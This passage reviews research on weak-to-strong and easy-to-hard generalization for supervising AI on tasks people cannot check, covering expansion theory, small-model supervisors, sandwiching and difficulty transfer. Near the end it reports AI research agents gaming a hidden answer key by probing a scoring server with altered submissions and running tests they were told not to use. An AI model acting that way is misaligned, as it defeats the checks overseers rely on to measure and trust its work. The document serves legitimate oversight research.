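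The SentenceBERT student reached 82% overall, compared with 89% after training on true labels. Lang and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels. Many studies use true labels for this, which Lang and colleagues say improves results a lot, but a laboratory with uncheckable tasks would not have them. The experiment covers short texts from a single website, each with two possible answers, and Lang and colleagues call it limited in scope.

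### Self-training and two-thirds coverage

Research on self-training, where a new model learns from the answers of an earlier one, already used the idea of expansion. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines it within a single population. Two images are neighbours if slightly altered copies of them can coincide. Expansion holds if, within a class such as pictures of dogs, any small enough group has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as itself. The new model is also penalised during training whenever it gives two neighbours different answers.

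The theorem assumes that c is above 3, that the earlier model's labels are wrong on less than a third of each class, and that few inputs have neighbours with a different right answer. If c is 5, the labels are wrong on 20% of inputs, and 1% of inputs have such neighbours, then the student's error is at most 12.5%.

The theorem assumes that every input has a label. Lang and colleagues adapt it by counting missing labels as wrong, but the adapted theorem requires reviewers to cover at least two-thirds of each class. The laboratory's reviewers cover 60% of the work and the film-review rule covers 6%, so both fall short. The training penalty also depends on c, which the laboratory would have to know in advance. Lang and colleagues' own theorem doesn't require that coverage or knowledge of c, but it assumes that the student is already robust enough. A laboratory could still use the penalty, because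 it can compare the student's answers on neighbouring unlabelled requests without knowing which answers are right.

### Inputs with easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose how inputs that reviewers can judge could teach a student about inputs they cannot. Some inputs contain both an easy pattern, which the weak supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student learns from them what the hard pattern means. The student can then judge inputs that contain only the hard pattern. Shin et al. call the share of inputs with both patterns the *overlap density*. It is unrelated to support overlap, which is about the chance that an input gets a label.

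In the laboratory, a broken patch might fail an obvious test and also contain a timing error that no reviewer would spot. The reviewers mark it as broken because of the test. After enough such patches, the student may learn to recognise timing errors and find them in patches that pass every test. It can't learn this if patches with timing errors always pass the tests, because the reviewers would not mark them as broken.

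Shin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's error on hard-only inputs, assuming that the correctly labelled inputs with both patterns expand to the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. In their main setting, the weak model also labels the hard-only inputs, but unreliably. They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter student. Nobody knows in advance which inputs contain both patterns, so they used an algorithm to guess. It sets aside the inputs on which the weak model is least confident, then searches the rest for inputs that resemble them.

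The student generally improved as the share of inputs with both patterns rose. With too few of these inputs it did worse than its supervisor, and with enough it came close to a student trained on true labels. In a simulation where the researchers controlled the patterns, the gains came mainly on inputs with only the hard pattern. They say real cases probably involve a more complex mechanism with several levels of difficulty.

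### Later theory

The reviewers could help the student by labelling only the patches they are most sure about. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) explains why this can backfire. The limits of Lang and colleagues depend on covered and uncovered inputs being similar, and stricter filtering of labels shrinks the covered set and makes it less like the rest. Suppose stricter reviewers cut the label error from 10% to 5% and the student's disagreement from 12% to 7%, but c falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The limit on the uncovered error still rises from 12% to 19%.

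Other recent theories explain the student's gains by the models and their training, with no mention of neighbours:

- Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gap in error between student and teacher depends on how far their answers differ.
- Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a small neural network that learns from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the gain. With little data, it may fit the wrong labels and fail.
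- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in an idealised type of network the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error halves, the student's falls to a quarter. With other tasks or stopping times, the gain shrinks or disappears.
- *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) asks whether a student can beat a teacher of equal capacity that trained by the same rule. Its analysis favours an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, and it cites experiments in which adding more eventually wiped out the gain.

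These results weaken the case for expansion as the only explanation of why students outperform their teachers. They do little to replace it on unchecked tasks, because they compare a student with a teacher that has an answer. They also suggest that the laboratory can make the student worse by collecting more weak labels or training for longer.

### What counts as a neighbour of an uncheckable task

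Removing one word from a film review can move it from the covered set to the uncovered set without changing its correct label. Such small steps between checkable and uncheckable work are much harder to find.

Task length is an example. Rewording a request for a month-long project produces another month-long project, so if reviewers can check only a day's work, rewording never leads to a labelled task. The laboratory could instead treat a project and each of its parts as neighbours, so that rebuilding a payment system is next to every day-long patch it contains. But neighbours may then have different correct verdicts. Each patch can be sound while the system fails, because one patch records prices in cents and another reads them as euros. The laboratory could also move up gradually, from one-day tasks to two-day tasks and so on, but it would have to apply the theorem many times, and errors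 can build up.

Forecasts have neighbours with nearly the same wording. "Will this bridge need major repairs by 2040?" differs only in its date from the same question about next year, which people can soon check. But the date can change the right answer, and a robust student, which gives both questions the same answer, will then be wrong on one of them.

In a new field, the closest labelled questions may be misleading. When nineteenth-century physicists asked whether light needs a medium, the obvious neighbours were questions about sound and water waves, which do need one. A robust student would have wrongly given the same answer for light. The expansion condition fails here because it counts only neighbours with the same right answer.

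When the domain changes, some groups may expand and others may not. A missing check on user input looks much the same in login code and encryption code, while a predictable random number may be harmless in one and disastrous in the other. In the earlier example, 50 of the 400 unchecked patches altered encryption code. Suppose that the same share of the unchecked broken patches, one in eight, altered encryption code, that these have no labelled neighbours, and that the rest expand with c = 0.8. A group containing 25% of the unchecked broken patches could then be half encryption patches, and would reach only half as many labelled patches as a group of the same size with none. This gives c = 0.4 with q = 0.25, and the limit rises from 12% to about 31%.

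Expansion is perhaps most plausible when tasks differ only in difficulty, because difficult work can contain the same kinds of fault as easy work. Shin and colleagues describe this case. Even then, expansion depends on enough checkable work containing the hard pattern.

The definition of neighbours has to be wide enough to reach labelled inputs but narrow enough that neighbours share the same right answer. If the laboratory counted all patches in the same programming language as neighbours, every group would contain plenty of labelled patches. But a student that passes some patches and rejects others would almost never be robust, so the theorem would not apply.

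### Measuring expansion takes the missing labels

Without knowing the right answers, the laboratory can measure how often the student contradicts the reviewers' labels and how often it changes its answer between neighbours, at least for working and broken patches combined. It can estimate the labels' error rate by having experts recheck some of the 600 pieces.

People cannot measure c in the same way on tasks they cannot check, because Lang and colleagues' procedure needs samples of covered and uncovered inputs with their true labels. The groups that have to expand are the student's mistakes and right answers on uncovered inputs, and nobody can tell these apart without knowing the right answers. Paraphrases also have to keep the original's right answer, and in the film experiment, a classifier trained on true labels filtered out those that did not.

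Even with true labels, the measurement is approximate. Nobody knows a fast way to check every possible group exactly, so the researchers looked only at the groups that their five trained students produced and took the smallest ratio. Another student might have produced a group that expands less, so the estimate of c could be too high. Using only one paraphrase of each review to stand in for all its neighbours tends to make the estimate too low. The researchers could not have looked for neighbours in the data itself, because a sample may contain no two neighbouring inputs even if the population expands. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with images, so they searched the images that an image-generating model could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours much closer to the misclassified images than any in a sample of 100,000.

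No cleverer procedure can work from the weak labels and unlabelled inputs alone, because these can be identical whether or not expansion holds. In the impossibility example with points on a line, let each point's neighbours be the points next to it. If the right answer is 0 everywhere, every unlabelled point has labelled neighbours with the same right answer, and expansion holds. If the data are the same but the right answer at the unlabelled points is 1, no labelled point shares it, and expansion fails.

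Lang and colleagues say they check expansion to gather evidence that their assumptions hold in the real world. The laboratory could likewise measure c on work for which it has right answers, such as patches with complete tests, but it would then have to assume that c is about the same for patches without tests. It could instead pay specialists for the right answers to some unchecked patches and measure c there, but it could also use those answers to count the student's mistakes directly.

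## Experiments that hide the right answer to imitate uncheckable tasks

Somebody needs the right answers to measure how well a student does on work its supervisors cannot check. Researchers therefore imitate such work with tasks whose right answers they already have. They keep those answers, called the *hidden ground truth*, from whoever supervises the student, and use them only at the end to score it.

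The laboratory could run such an experiment on old patches that come with complete tests. It would hide the tests from its reviewers, train a student on the reviewers' verdicts, and then run the tests. The experiment works only if the supervisor is too weak for the task, which researchers arrange in several ways.

### A small model in place of the human

The founding study is by Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI. They replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and trained a much larger one on its labels. For each task they took three steps:

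1. They trained the small model on right answers, then had it label examples it had not seen. These became the weak labels.
2. They trained the large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They call this score the strong ceiling.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had previously learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

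The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. PGR does not reflect the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so scores of 90%, 91% and 92% also give 50%. Measuring all three scores and training the ceiling model require the right answers, so nobody can compute a PGR for a task that really is uncheckable.

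The small model labels every input the student trains on, and the test inputs come from the same source. For the laboratory, this would mean that a weak reviewer had judged all 1,000 pieces, many of them badly, so there would be no uncovered set. Experiments that give the student reliable labels only on easy examples are a separate kind.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into choices between two answers. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of several chatbot replies a person preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. Developers use reward models as the automatic judge in RLHF.

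| | PGR with ordinary training | PGR as the student grows | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
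| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low | First training the student to predict the replies, without the preferences |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. In the chess method, a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for the next. The chess method gave small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

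The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if it repeats some errors. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Burns and colleagues call stopping at peak accuracy cheating, because finding the peak requires the right answers.

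Training on weak labels also made the right answer easier to extract from the large model's internal activations, a change its own answers did not fully reflect. The researchers used right answers to train a linear classifier to read the solution from those activations. Such classifiers averaged 72% before the large model trained on weak labels and 78% afterward, while full training on right answers gave 82%. Training the classifier still requires right answers, which the laboratory does not have for its 400 pieces.

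### Errors that are easy to copy and answers that leak

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a more capable model, and both could make the results too optimistic.

Future models may copy their supervisors' errors more easily than the students in these experiments did. Larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, possibly because nothing in their pretraining had taught them to predict a small model's answers. But a model that has read vast amounts of human writing is likely to be very good at predicting what people think. If the laboratory's reviewers always miss timing errors, the student may learn which patches reviewers pass, because that rule fits the 600 labels better than correct judgments would.

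The second difference is *pretraining leakage*. People discuss science questions and chess positions online, so the large model may have already seen good answers to similar tasks. The weak labels then only have to prompt it to use what it has read. Abilities that no human has don't appear in human writing, so they may be harder to draw out. As a first test, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet.

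The study also assumes that the supervisor labels the kind of data it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare a supervisor facing unfamiliar data to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs altered in 19 different ways. The student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 alterations. The laboratory would be in the same situation if reviewers who know only login code judged encryption patches.

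As a remedy, Jeon and colleagues use several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much to rely on each. They start training with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and report gains of more than 30% over other methods on unfamiliar data. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which it was. The method would likely help less if all the supervisors made the same mistakes.

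*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports two of these findings with upper and lower bounds on the student's error. The supervisor has to perform well on new cases and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Training also has to stop before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes.

### Sandwiching: non-experts supervise, experts score

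Using people as the weak supervisor removes the worry that small models make different mistakes from humans. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed practising on models that already contain more knowledge than some of their users have. Its example was GPT-3, an early large language model that was trained on a great deal of medical text but answered health questions like a random internet user. The challenge is for people without medical training to get the best advice the model could give.

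This design became known as *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the result. The experts are not allowed to contribute to training. A commenter on the essay insisted on this condition, and Cotra agreed that it was a major goal.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it is reliable. In the outer loop, experts check whether it is, and researchers revise the method. The goal is a method that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, because a laboratory cannot run the outer loop on work that nobody can check.

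Their own experiment was a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the best automatic method 66% and people with the assistant 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67%, 77% and 94%.

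The participants were much less reliable than they believed. The researchers combined their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

Two decisions in the experiment show how hard it is to keep a supervisor weak. Each group had five members, but the results cover only four, because one person in each did far better than the rest without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). Including them would have raised the unassisted averages from 57% to about 63% on the exams and from 49% to about 57% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues call this a real but unavoidable selection effect. They also told participants the right answer after every question. Accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so participants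 probably learned little from this feedback. But the feedback meant they didn't have to judge when their method was good enough to trust.

The time limit on the stories follows another suggestion from the discussion of Cotra's essay, to give people who can do a task too little time or withhold some facts from them. For example, judges could answer questions about a paper after reading only its abstract, then provide the answer key after reading the whole paper. This is cheaper than hiring experts. But more time fixes this kind of weakness, and it may not help a reviewer who doesn't understand encryption.

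Another commenter doubted that sandwiching would produce solutions that businesspeople had not found in centuries. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a better one.

### Christiano's test of honesty

In these experiments, the supervisor gives a judgment on every question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an experiment in which the supervisors give no judgment on whole kinds of question. A model has learned to predict text in English and French, and supervisors who know only English want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about the literal meaning of words with a dictionary, but they cannot check its answers about tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad.

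The researchers train the model on grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers score the answers. The model already uses tone to predict the next word of a French text, so it has some of the knowledge it needs. The experiment tests whether it reports that knowledge without having been rewarded for doing so. Christiano recommended comparing two models on the same kind of question, one trained on it and one not, because some kinds of question may be harder than others.

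Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail and that adding a check for plausibility would help. Supervisors who know no French can still tell that a model has not answered the question if they ask whether a writer is angry or sad and it merely translates a word. Penalising such answers leaves models that report the tone truthfully and models that make up plausible answers. Since the model also has to be truthful about grammar and meaning, being truthful about everything might be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, while a researcher who replied to him put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%.

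Christiano worried that honesty may be easier to learn on questions about French sentences than on questions no human can answer, because honest answers about the sentences resemble pretraining text and convincing bluffs do not. To avoid this, he suggested using models that explain their play in a game such as StarCraft without having been trained on any text about it. He also doubted that the difference between grammar and tone resembles the difference between what people can and cannot check.

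The result might also be hard to interpret, because training on tone teaches the model what people mean by the word as well as rewarding honesty about it. Another reply gave a hypothetical result in which the model trained on tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and the model trained only for plausibility does so 17% of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively count that as a negative result.

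### Results published after the model's cutoff

Experimenters can test a model on studies that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, because it cannot have read their results. The model predicts each study's outcome from its question and method, and the experimenters check the prediction against the published result. Human judges who have not read the study can rate the predictions without knowing which are right.

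This design avoids leaked answers only if the results did not circulate earlier as drafts or conference talks. It also covers only questions that researchers settled and published, usually within a few years of the cutoff.

### Automated researchers and the hidden key

By 2026, AI agents were running weak-to-strong experiments themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

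The agents' best method also worked on two other datasets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that its PGR was 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse. The team also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, but the half-point gain was within the noise.

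The researchers had removed the right answers from the agents' workspace. The agents submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned only a PGR. They still found ways to use the key:

- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next.
- They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed. The version with the higher PGR revealed the right answer to that question.
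- On the code dataset, they wrote and ran tests on the programs they were supposed to judge with the help of the weak labels.

The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected, but acknowledged that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, the data people use to choose between methods. Restricting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. People can also use test answers to choose between methods, though more slowly. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their methods against the right answers many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

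The stand-in task was uncheckable only as long as the agents followed the rules, since anyone looking for a way to check the code could easily run tests on it.

### Every stand-in has an answer key

Experimenters need right answers to score the student, so they can only use tasks whose answers somebody was able to find. This leaves out tasks that nobody can check. Experimenters therefore select tasks by whether people can check them, which is the property they want to study, much as a lender has repayment records only for the loans it approved.

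The problem is smaller when outside specialists can check some of the work. Suppose that, with unlimited time, they could check 300 of the 400 unchecked pieces, and nobody could check the other 100. The laboratory runs a hidden-answer experiment on a random sample of the 300 and finds 80% right, which suggests 240 correct pieces. Adding the 570 correct pieces among the 600 already checked gives 810. The last 100 could all be right or all be wrong, so overall accuracy is between 81% and 91%, ignoring sampling error, and more experiments of this kind would not narrow that range.

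Researchers rarely draw a random sample even of the 300. They use exam questions, puzzles and public datasets, which tend to have short answers and clear criteria. Somebody has usually written the answers down, so leakage is more likely than on tasks without an answer key. Cotra wanted to concentrate on fuzzy tasks, and health advice is one. But as a commenter on her essay pointed out, people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, so experiments on it leave out cases where people disagree about what a good answer is. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose weak-to-strong training as the problem for its agents because that problem has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

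The designs also cover the five differences between checked and unchecked work unevenly. In the table, "varied" means that the design puts the supervisor in a worse position, or makes the tested work different, in that respect.

| Design | Length | Delay before results show | Novelty | Field | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model supervises a large one | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
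| Small model supervises on unfamiliar data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Varied |
| Non-experts supervise, experts score | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Judges lack time or the full text | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| One kind of question goes unsupervised | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |
| Results published after the cutoff | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Not controlled |

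Difficulty in these experiments is relative to the supervisor. The table's entry for length is based on 5,000-word stories and a five-minute limit, far short of a month-long project. Only the last design varies delay, and only for as long as researchers are willing to wait. No design in the table covers work that is at once long, new and slow to show its faults.

### Testing the mechanism rather than the destination

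People who use stand-ins can accept these objections and still defend the method. They think an experiment with a small supervisor is useful because it shows how a student comes to outperform its labels, and that process could be the same on tasks without an answer key. For this reason, Burns and colleagues want to know when and why generalization works, and they don't consider good benchmark scores alone enough for high-stakes use. Cotra describes her proposal as practice for a later problem. Methods that people develop on scaled-down versions of a problem may carry over to the full problem even if the scores do not.

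Initial experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students gain more when the supervisor's errors are hard to copy. The laboratory could test whether its reviewers' errors are hard to copy by having experts recheck some of the 600 labels and seeing whether the student repeats the mistakes they find. Burns and colleagues also list signs of good generalization that might be measurable without an answer key, such as consistent answers to related questions.

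The defence requires the mechanism to be the same across tasks, and the stand-ins give mixed evidence for that. With a fixed supervisor, a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less on chess. A different remedy worked best in each of the three settings (language, chess and reward modelling). Burns and colleagues say it is an open question why their language and reward-modelling results differ. If researchers cannot yet explain why two tasks with answer keys behave differently, they have little basis for predicting how a task without one will behave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on easier proxies requires such a prediction, since nobody can evaluate the result directly.

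Failures on stand-in tasks are probably more informative than successes. Leaked answers and clear criteria should make a stand-in easier than the task it imitates, so a method that fails on the stand-in is hard to trust on the real task. Christiano makes a similar argument about his French experiment. The model there already has the knowledge it needs, so a failure could not be blamed on missing knowledge that a larger model might supply. But a failure can still come from the scale of the experiment. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models and might work on more capable ones.

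Wen and colleagues' method relied on the untrained model's own preference between two replies. When it produced no gain on Claude Sonnet 4, they traced the failure to preferences that were too weak to correct the labels. Understanding this mechanism could help with tasks that nobody can check, because a laboratory can measure the strength of those preferences without right answers. But Wen and colleagues identified the cause only after scoring the method on data with an answer key.

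## Experiments that train on easy tasks and test on hard ones

Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* have the same setup as the laboratory, where reviewers label only the 600 pieces they can judge. The researchers train the student on reliable labels for easy tasks, then test it on hard tasks whose answers they have withheld.

### Seven ways to call a question hard

An early and optimistic result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used four public sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU), yes/no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and school mathematics word problems (GSM8K). They sorted the questions by seven measures:

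- the school grade that would normally be able to answer
- an expert's rating of the difficulty
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- the loss, or how badly smaller models predict the right answer after training on similar questions

When measuring difficulty by word count, answer length or loss, the researchers labeled the easiest 30% of a dataset easy and the hardest 30% hard. They chose the cut-offs for the other measures by hand. In GSM8K, for example, easy problems take two or three steps and hard ones take six to eleven.

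They gave Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In other tests they trained it, or a simple classifier on top of it, on 160 examples. They then compared three scores on the hard questions and calculated the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

"Easy" is the score after seeing easy examples, "hard" is the score after seeing the same number of hard examples, and "unsupervised" is the score after seeing none. If the three scores are 48%, 50% and 40%, the SGR is 80%. Unlike the PGR, the SGR compares the student with its own unsupervised score, so a strong student gets no credit for beating a weak supervisor if it could already do so without labels.

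The SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures when the examples were in the prompt. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Results were worse on GSM8K when the researchers trained the model instead of prompting it.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples instead draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, largely regardless of how hard the examples are. They also checked whether the examples merely showed the model what format to answer in, but trivially simple prompts in the right format did not explain the results, because performance varied with the difficulty of the examples.

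The widest gap tested was between third-grade science and college science and mathematics. Training on high-school examples recovered nearly all of the supervision gap on the college questions, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples and 57% for third-grade examples. The high-school and college questions came from the same dataset, but the third- and eighth-grade questions came from ARC, so the change of dataset may explain part of the drop.

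When the researchers assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. They also tested the effect of wrong labels on MMLU, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often. Easy labels gave better results once 10% of them, and therefore 20% of the hard labels, were wrong. The laboratory's reviewers get only 5% wrong, so if they were wrong on 10% of the harder work, this result would not be a reason to leave that work unlabelled.

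### Competition mathematics, levels 1 to 3

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), another early study, used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers had solutions for levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as questions without answers. Their models were two versions of Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics.

They trained a solver on the easy solutions, and also a judge, a reward model that scores solutions. One kind of judge predicts whether each step is correct, another predicts whether the whole solution is correct, and a third predicts both. They used the judge in two ways. In re-ranking, the solver writes many solutions to a problem and the judge's scores determine the final answer. In reinforcement learning, the solver is trained further on problems, with the judge's scores as its reward.

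The study's best-known figures are 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, and 52.5% for the 34-billion-parameter model with 1,024 solutions per problem. Both are scores on 500 test problems from all five levels. On the hard levels alone, the smaller model did much worse:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
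| Solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Solutions to levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Solutions to levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning with a judge that trained on levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. Reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 42, and of easy problems from 105 to 128. Easy problems, the kind that already had labels, therefore accounted for 23 of the net gain of 26.

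The solutions to levels 4 and 5 did not help the solver with those levels either (second row). This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that labels for easy problems can work as well as labels for hard ones. But the match is less encouraging here, because the model solves about one hard problem in seven with either.

Another limitation is that the researchers decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels. This means they used correct answers to hard problems to pick the best version of the model, which the laboratory could not do.

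Re-ranking gave stronger evidence of transfer. The judge's advantage over a plain majority vote was larger on harder problems, although the judge was trained only on labels for easy ones. Results were similar in programming, where the researchers trained a judge on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs for each harder one. With the larger model, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%. At least one of the 16 programs was right for about 18% of these problems, so when there was a working program, the judge chose one somewhat more than half the time. On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three.

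### Why a judge may transfer further than a solver

A solver that gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time solves 73% of three-step problems and 35% of ten-step ones. If it tries a ten-step problem 16 times and its errors are independent, at least one attempt is almost certain to be right. A judge that can recognise that attempt will do far better than the solver alone. The judge only has to check solutions, and it can assess each step without having produced the earlier ones.

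Checking single steps also gives a judge more familiar material. A level 5 solution contains algebra much like that in a level 2 solution, so its steps resemble labelled steps even if the problem as a whole resembles no labelled problem. In terms of the expansion condition, dividing the solution into steps connects the hard problems to the easy ones.

Theory supports part of this explanation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies judges that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability under a language model. The paper proves that such a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones even if the model would almost never write a right answer itself. For example, raising the right answer's probability from one in a million to three in a million would be useless for solving the problem, but enough to rank that answer above wrong ones whose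 probability has not risen. The theorem is about what a judge needs to be able to do, and does not guarantee that a judge trained on easy problems will be right about hard ones.

The explanation also has limits:

- If a solver makes the same mistake in all 16 attempts, there is no right answer for the judge to pick.
- Every step of a solution can be valid while the approach as a whole fails to answer the question. The judge that scored both the steps and the whole solution did best when people had labelled the steps, but brought no significant gain when the step labels came from an automatic method.
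- Some tasks, such as recalling a fact, do not divide into steps, and the judge has no advantage on them.
- A solver that trains against a judge may learn to exploit its errors. Sun and colleagues suspect that this kind of over-optimisation explains why choosing the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than a vote weighted by scores.

The judge's advantage for the laboratory is greatest on work like a multi-file patch, where reviewers have labelled similar changes in single files. The advantage is smaller for a research plan, whose individual steps may all look reasonable.

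### Later results and wider gaps

Later studies have had less encouraging results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten bins of difficulty, then trained models on some bins and tested them on others. It estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is (here, each model). Transfer fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. This held across model families, sizes and datasets.

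The decline that Hase and colleagues saw only at their widest gaps may therefore be general. Their measures were also cruder, since splitting questions into easy, medium and hard can hide a gradual decline.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) finds that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones better than the reverse. The study trained five models, each on a single difficulty level, and tested all of them on an equal mix of the five levels. The models trained on levels 4 and 5 outperformed those trained on levels 1 to 3 at every level, including the easy ones. The result held for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. This is a problem for laboratories, because training on the easy tasks they have labels for transfers less well.

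Sun and colleagues had found the opposite. In one of their comparisons, a solver trained only on hard problems, with correct final answers as its reward, solved 9.2% of the hard test problems, while one trained only on easy problems solved 14.1%. One possible reason is that their solver started out solving only 12% of hard problems, so it was rarely rewarded. A model that already solves more hard problems would have more successes to learn from. If so, the usefulness of hard training data depends partly on the model being trained.

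*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares practice on problems whose answers a simple matching rule can check with practice on problems where such a rule is less accurate. It scored the models' answers during training either with the rule or with another model as judge:

| Source of the reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 39.6 | 35.7 |
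| Model as judge | 41.2 | 43.4 |

Training on the hard-to-verify problems made the student worse when the matching rule set the rewards, because the rewards were less accurate. It made the student better when the model was the judge, even though the judge in that test had no reference answers. If training on easy-to-verify problems carried over completely, the harder ones would have added nothing. The difference of about two points suggests that, with a good enough judge, the student can learn something from the harder problems that it can't learn from the easy ones. However, these problems are hard for a matching rule to verify, and a mathematician might still be able to check them.

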